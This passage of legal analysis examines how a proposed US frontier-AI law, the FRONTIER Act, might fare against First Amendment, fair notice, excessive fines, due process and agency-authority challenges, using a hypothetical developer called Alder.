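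If Alder's model is speech, the reason for suspending it affects how strictly a court would review the suspension. In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (Tallman, 2026), a Ninth Circuit panel blocked a California law protecting workers who skip meetings about an employer's political or religious opinions. The court used strict scrutiny because the law, although it regulated how employers treated their workers, applied only when employers discussed certain subjects. Alder could argue that strict scrutiny should also apply to an order suspending its model for explaining how to grow a virus, because the order depended on what the model had told users.

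The government would have two good precedents for defending penalties against a First Amendment challenge. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied to a law that could shut down the app in the United States. It upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny because Congress was concerned with Chinese control of Americans' data, not with particular messages. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court applied a more demanding test and upheld a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups.

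An order against a model that hacks computers on its own would be the easiest to defend, because breaking into a hospital's network isn't speech. An order forbidding Alder to publish its model weights would be harder to defend, because Alder would call it a prior restraint (a ban on speech before publication), and courts are especially suspicious of those.

Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest under any test, so the dispute would mostly be about whether the order went further than necessary. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary restrict particular uses or channels instead of the whole model. An order that blocked only the dangerous function would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than a complete shutdown. If Alder couldn't separate that function from the rest of the model, the government would have a good reason to suspend the whole model.

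### Did the developer have fair notice?

The government can't punish a company for breaking a rule without first giving it a reasonable chance to know what the law required. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside sanctions against broadcasters for brief swearing and nudity because the Federal Communications Commission changed its policy after the broadcasts.

A standard can still be broad, especially when it regulates businesses and carries civil penalties. *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court decision, is probably the best guide for AI. Hackers had stolen card details from a hotel group three times, and the company argued that it couldn't know from a ban on "unfair" practices what cybersecurity the law required. The court held that the statute gave enough notice because it required companies to weigh the harm to consumers against the benefits.

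That reasoning would help defend the FRONTIER Act's standard of "acceptable" mitigation, which also compares benefits with risks. Alder would reply that a hotel can estimate the cost of stolen cards, but nobody knows the probability of an engineered pandemic. The objection is serious, but the bill mostly avoids it by attaching fines to deadlines, reports and Alder's own framework, while the verifiers have to apply the broad standard.

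Fair notice would become a bigger problem if Congress fined developers for having "unacceptable" safeguards. A duty to carry out a verifier's written recommendation would be less open to that challenge. If the verifier told a developer to block a certain kind of request by 1 May, the developer could hardly claim that it hadn't known what to do.

xAI has made a similar objection to "reasonable care" in Colorado's law, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. It also says the law's vagueness "invites arbitrary enforcement", in a passage quoted in Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act*. The case produced no early answer, because in April the parties agreed to pause it while Colorado considered changing the law, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reported.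 The vagueness claim would be weaker than it sounds, since juries have applied "reasonable care" in negligence cases for well over a century.

Negligence suits, though, compensate victims, while a fine of $1 million a day is meant to punish. If Congress adopted a duty of care, it would solve both the notice problem and the dispute over dates by fining a developer only for ignoring an order that named the missing precaution. A developer that followed published guidance in good faith could also have a defense.

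The July text also needs some simple corrections. Its definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power set out in "subsection (l)", but that section of the bill has only numbered paragraphs. The drafters plainly meant paragraph 12, and a judge would probably read it that way, but it would be foolish to leave the argument open in a law with fines this large.

### Is the fine excessive?

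The Eighth Amendment forbids "excessive fines". In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the government tried to take $357,144 from a man who had failed to report that he was carrying it out of the country. The money was lawfully his. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that taking all of it would be "grossly disproportional" to the offense, noting that the maximum fine under the sentencing guidelines was $5,000.

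The Supreme Court has not decided whether the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines protects corporations. It left the question open in 1989, and some lower courts have since assumed that it does. Lower courts have also upheld penalties far larger than the harm. In *Yates v. Pinellas Hematology & Oncology* (2021), an appeals court approved a judgment of about $1.18 million against a medical practice whose 214 false claims had cost Medicare $755.54. The court gave weight to the penalties Congress had chosen and to the need to deter fraud.

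Alder's best argument would be against a large fine for a harmless mistake. If it followed a sound framework but published it 200 days late because of a clerical error, a court might well find the FRONTIER Act's maximum fine of $200 million excessive. A $1 billion fine for skipping the biology exam would be easier to defend, because it would be a little over twice the $450 million Alder gained and half the $2 billion in expected harm from the earlier example.

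Because the bill sets only a maximum fine for most violations, a judge could avoid the constitutional question by imposing a smaller one. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge because its fine of $1 million a day is a minimum, even for a trivial violation by a start-up.

Congress could protect large fines from constitutional challenges by telling judges to consider the developer's gain, the danger it created, its intent, and its size. Courts disagree about whether the Eighth Amendment itself requires them to consider if a fine would ruin the defendant. A statutory rule on ability to pay would make that disagreement matter less.

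### Can an order come before a hearing?

Due process usually requires notice and some kind of hearing before the government takes away property. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide which procedures are required by weighing the private interest, the government's interest, and the risk of a mistake along with the value of extra safeguards. In an emergency, the hearing can come afterwards.

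The Supreme Court applied that exception in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), upholding orders that immediately closed dangerous mines. A mine operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a decision on a bank official's suspension, but a grand jury had already indicted him, which gave the regulator independent grounds for acting.

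The FRONTIER Act's 30-day deadline for a hearing and decision falls between those two. Courts would probably accept it in a real emergency, especially because Alder could see all the information behind the order, which is more than an appeals court required in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). That court held that a company forced to sell its wind farms had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

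The penalties for defying a provisional order are a bigger problem. If Alder is sure the Secretary has made a mistake and keeps its model running for all 45 days, it could owe up to $450 million. If the Secretary never issues a final order, no court can review whether the facts justified the provisional one. The bill separately forbids a judge in a penalty case to reconsider a final order. That provision doesn't mention provisional orders, so Alder could argue that a judge may reconsider those, but the general ban on reviewing them suggests that a judge may not.

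The federal appeals court in Washington upheld a similar scheme in *General Electric v. Jackson* (2010), but that scheme had protections that this one lacks. Under the federal law on toxic waste sites, the Environmental Protection Agency can order a cleanup without a prior hearing and seek daily fines from a company that refuses. The court upheld the law because a judge would review the order before any fine, and the company would owe nothing unless it had refused willfully and without sufficient cause.

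The FRONTIER Act requires willfulness for prison but not for civil fines. Alder could still challenge the constitutionality of the emergency powers, and it would have a good chance of defeating a fine based on an order that no judge could review. Congress should let a developer defend itself in a penalty case by proving that a provisional order was unlawful, unless the developer has already had a fair chance to challenge that order in court.

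### Did Congress authorize the rule?

A rule is invalid if the agency had no power to write it, even if the rule is fair. Under *Loper Bright*, judges interpret unclear statutes for themselves, but Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by letting it define a term or decide what is "appropriate". The court then checks that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and reasoned properly.

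The Under Secretary's rules on the minimum contents of frameworks would be fairly secure against legal challenge because the FRONTIER Act expressly calls for them. A rule defining "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" would be less secure, since Congress has defined the phrase and hasn't clearly asked the Under Secretary to refine it. If Congress wants engineers rather than judges to decide how to estimate those risks, the bill should explicitly give the Under Secretary that job.

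Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to exercise a power of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a little-used part of the Clean Air Act didn't let the agency make power companies shift from coal to cleaner sources. The doctrine would be a serious obstacle to an administration that tried to use an old trade or procurement law to create a national licensing system for AI models. It is a weaker objection to the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, because the act expressly lets the Secretary suspend frontier models.

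A developer might also argue that Congress had given the agency too much of its lawmaking power. Statutes usually survive this challenge if they give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court applied that test and voted 6–3 to uphold a system of charges on phone companies. The FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and risks would probably pass, although some justices want a stricter test.

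When the government sues to enforce a rule, the developer gets another chance to challenge it. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a district court deciding a civil enforcement case generally isn't bound by an agency's interpretation of the statute. A developer could therefore wait to be sued and then argue that the Under Secretary had misread the law years earlier. Congress can prevent this by requiring challenges to a rule within, say, 60 days of publication, with an exception for companies that had no fair chance to bring one in time. Regulators and developers would then know early which rules they could rely on.
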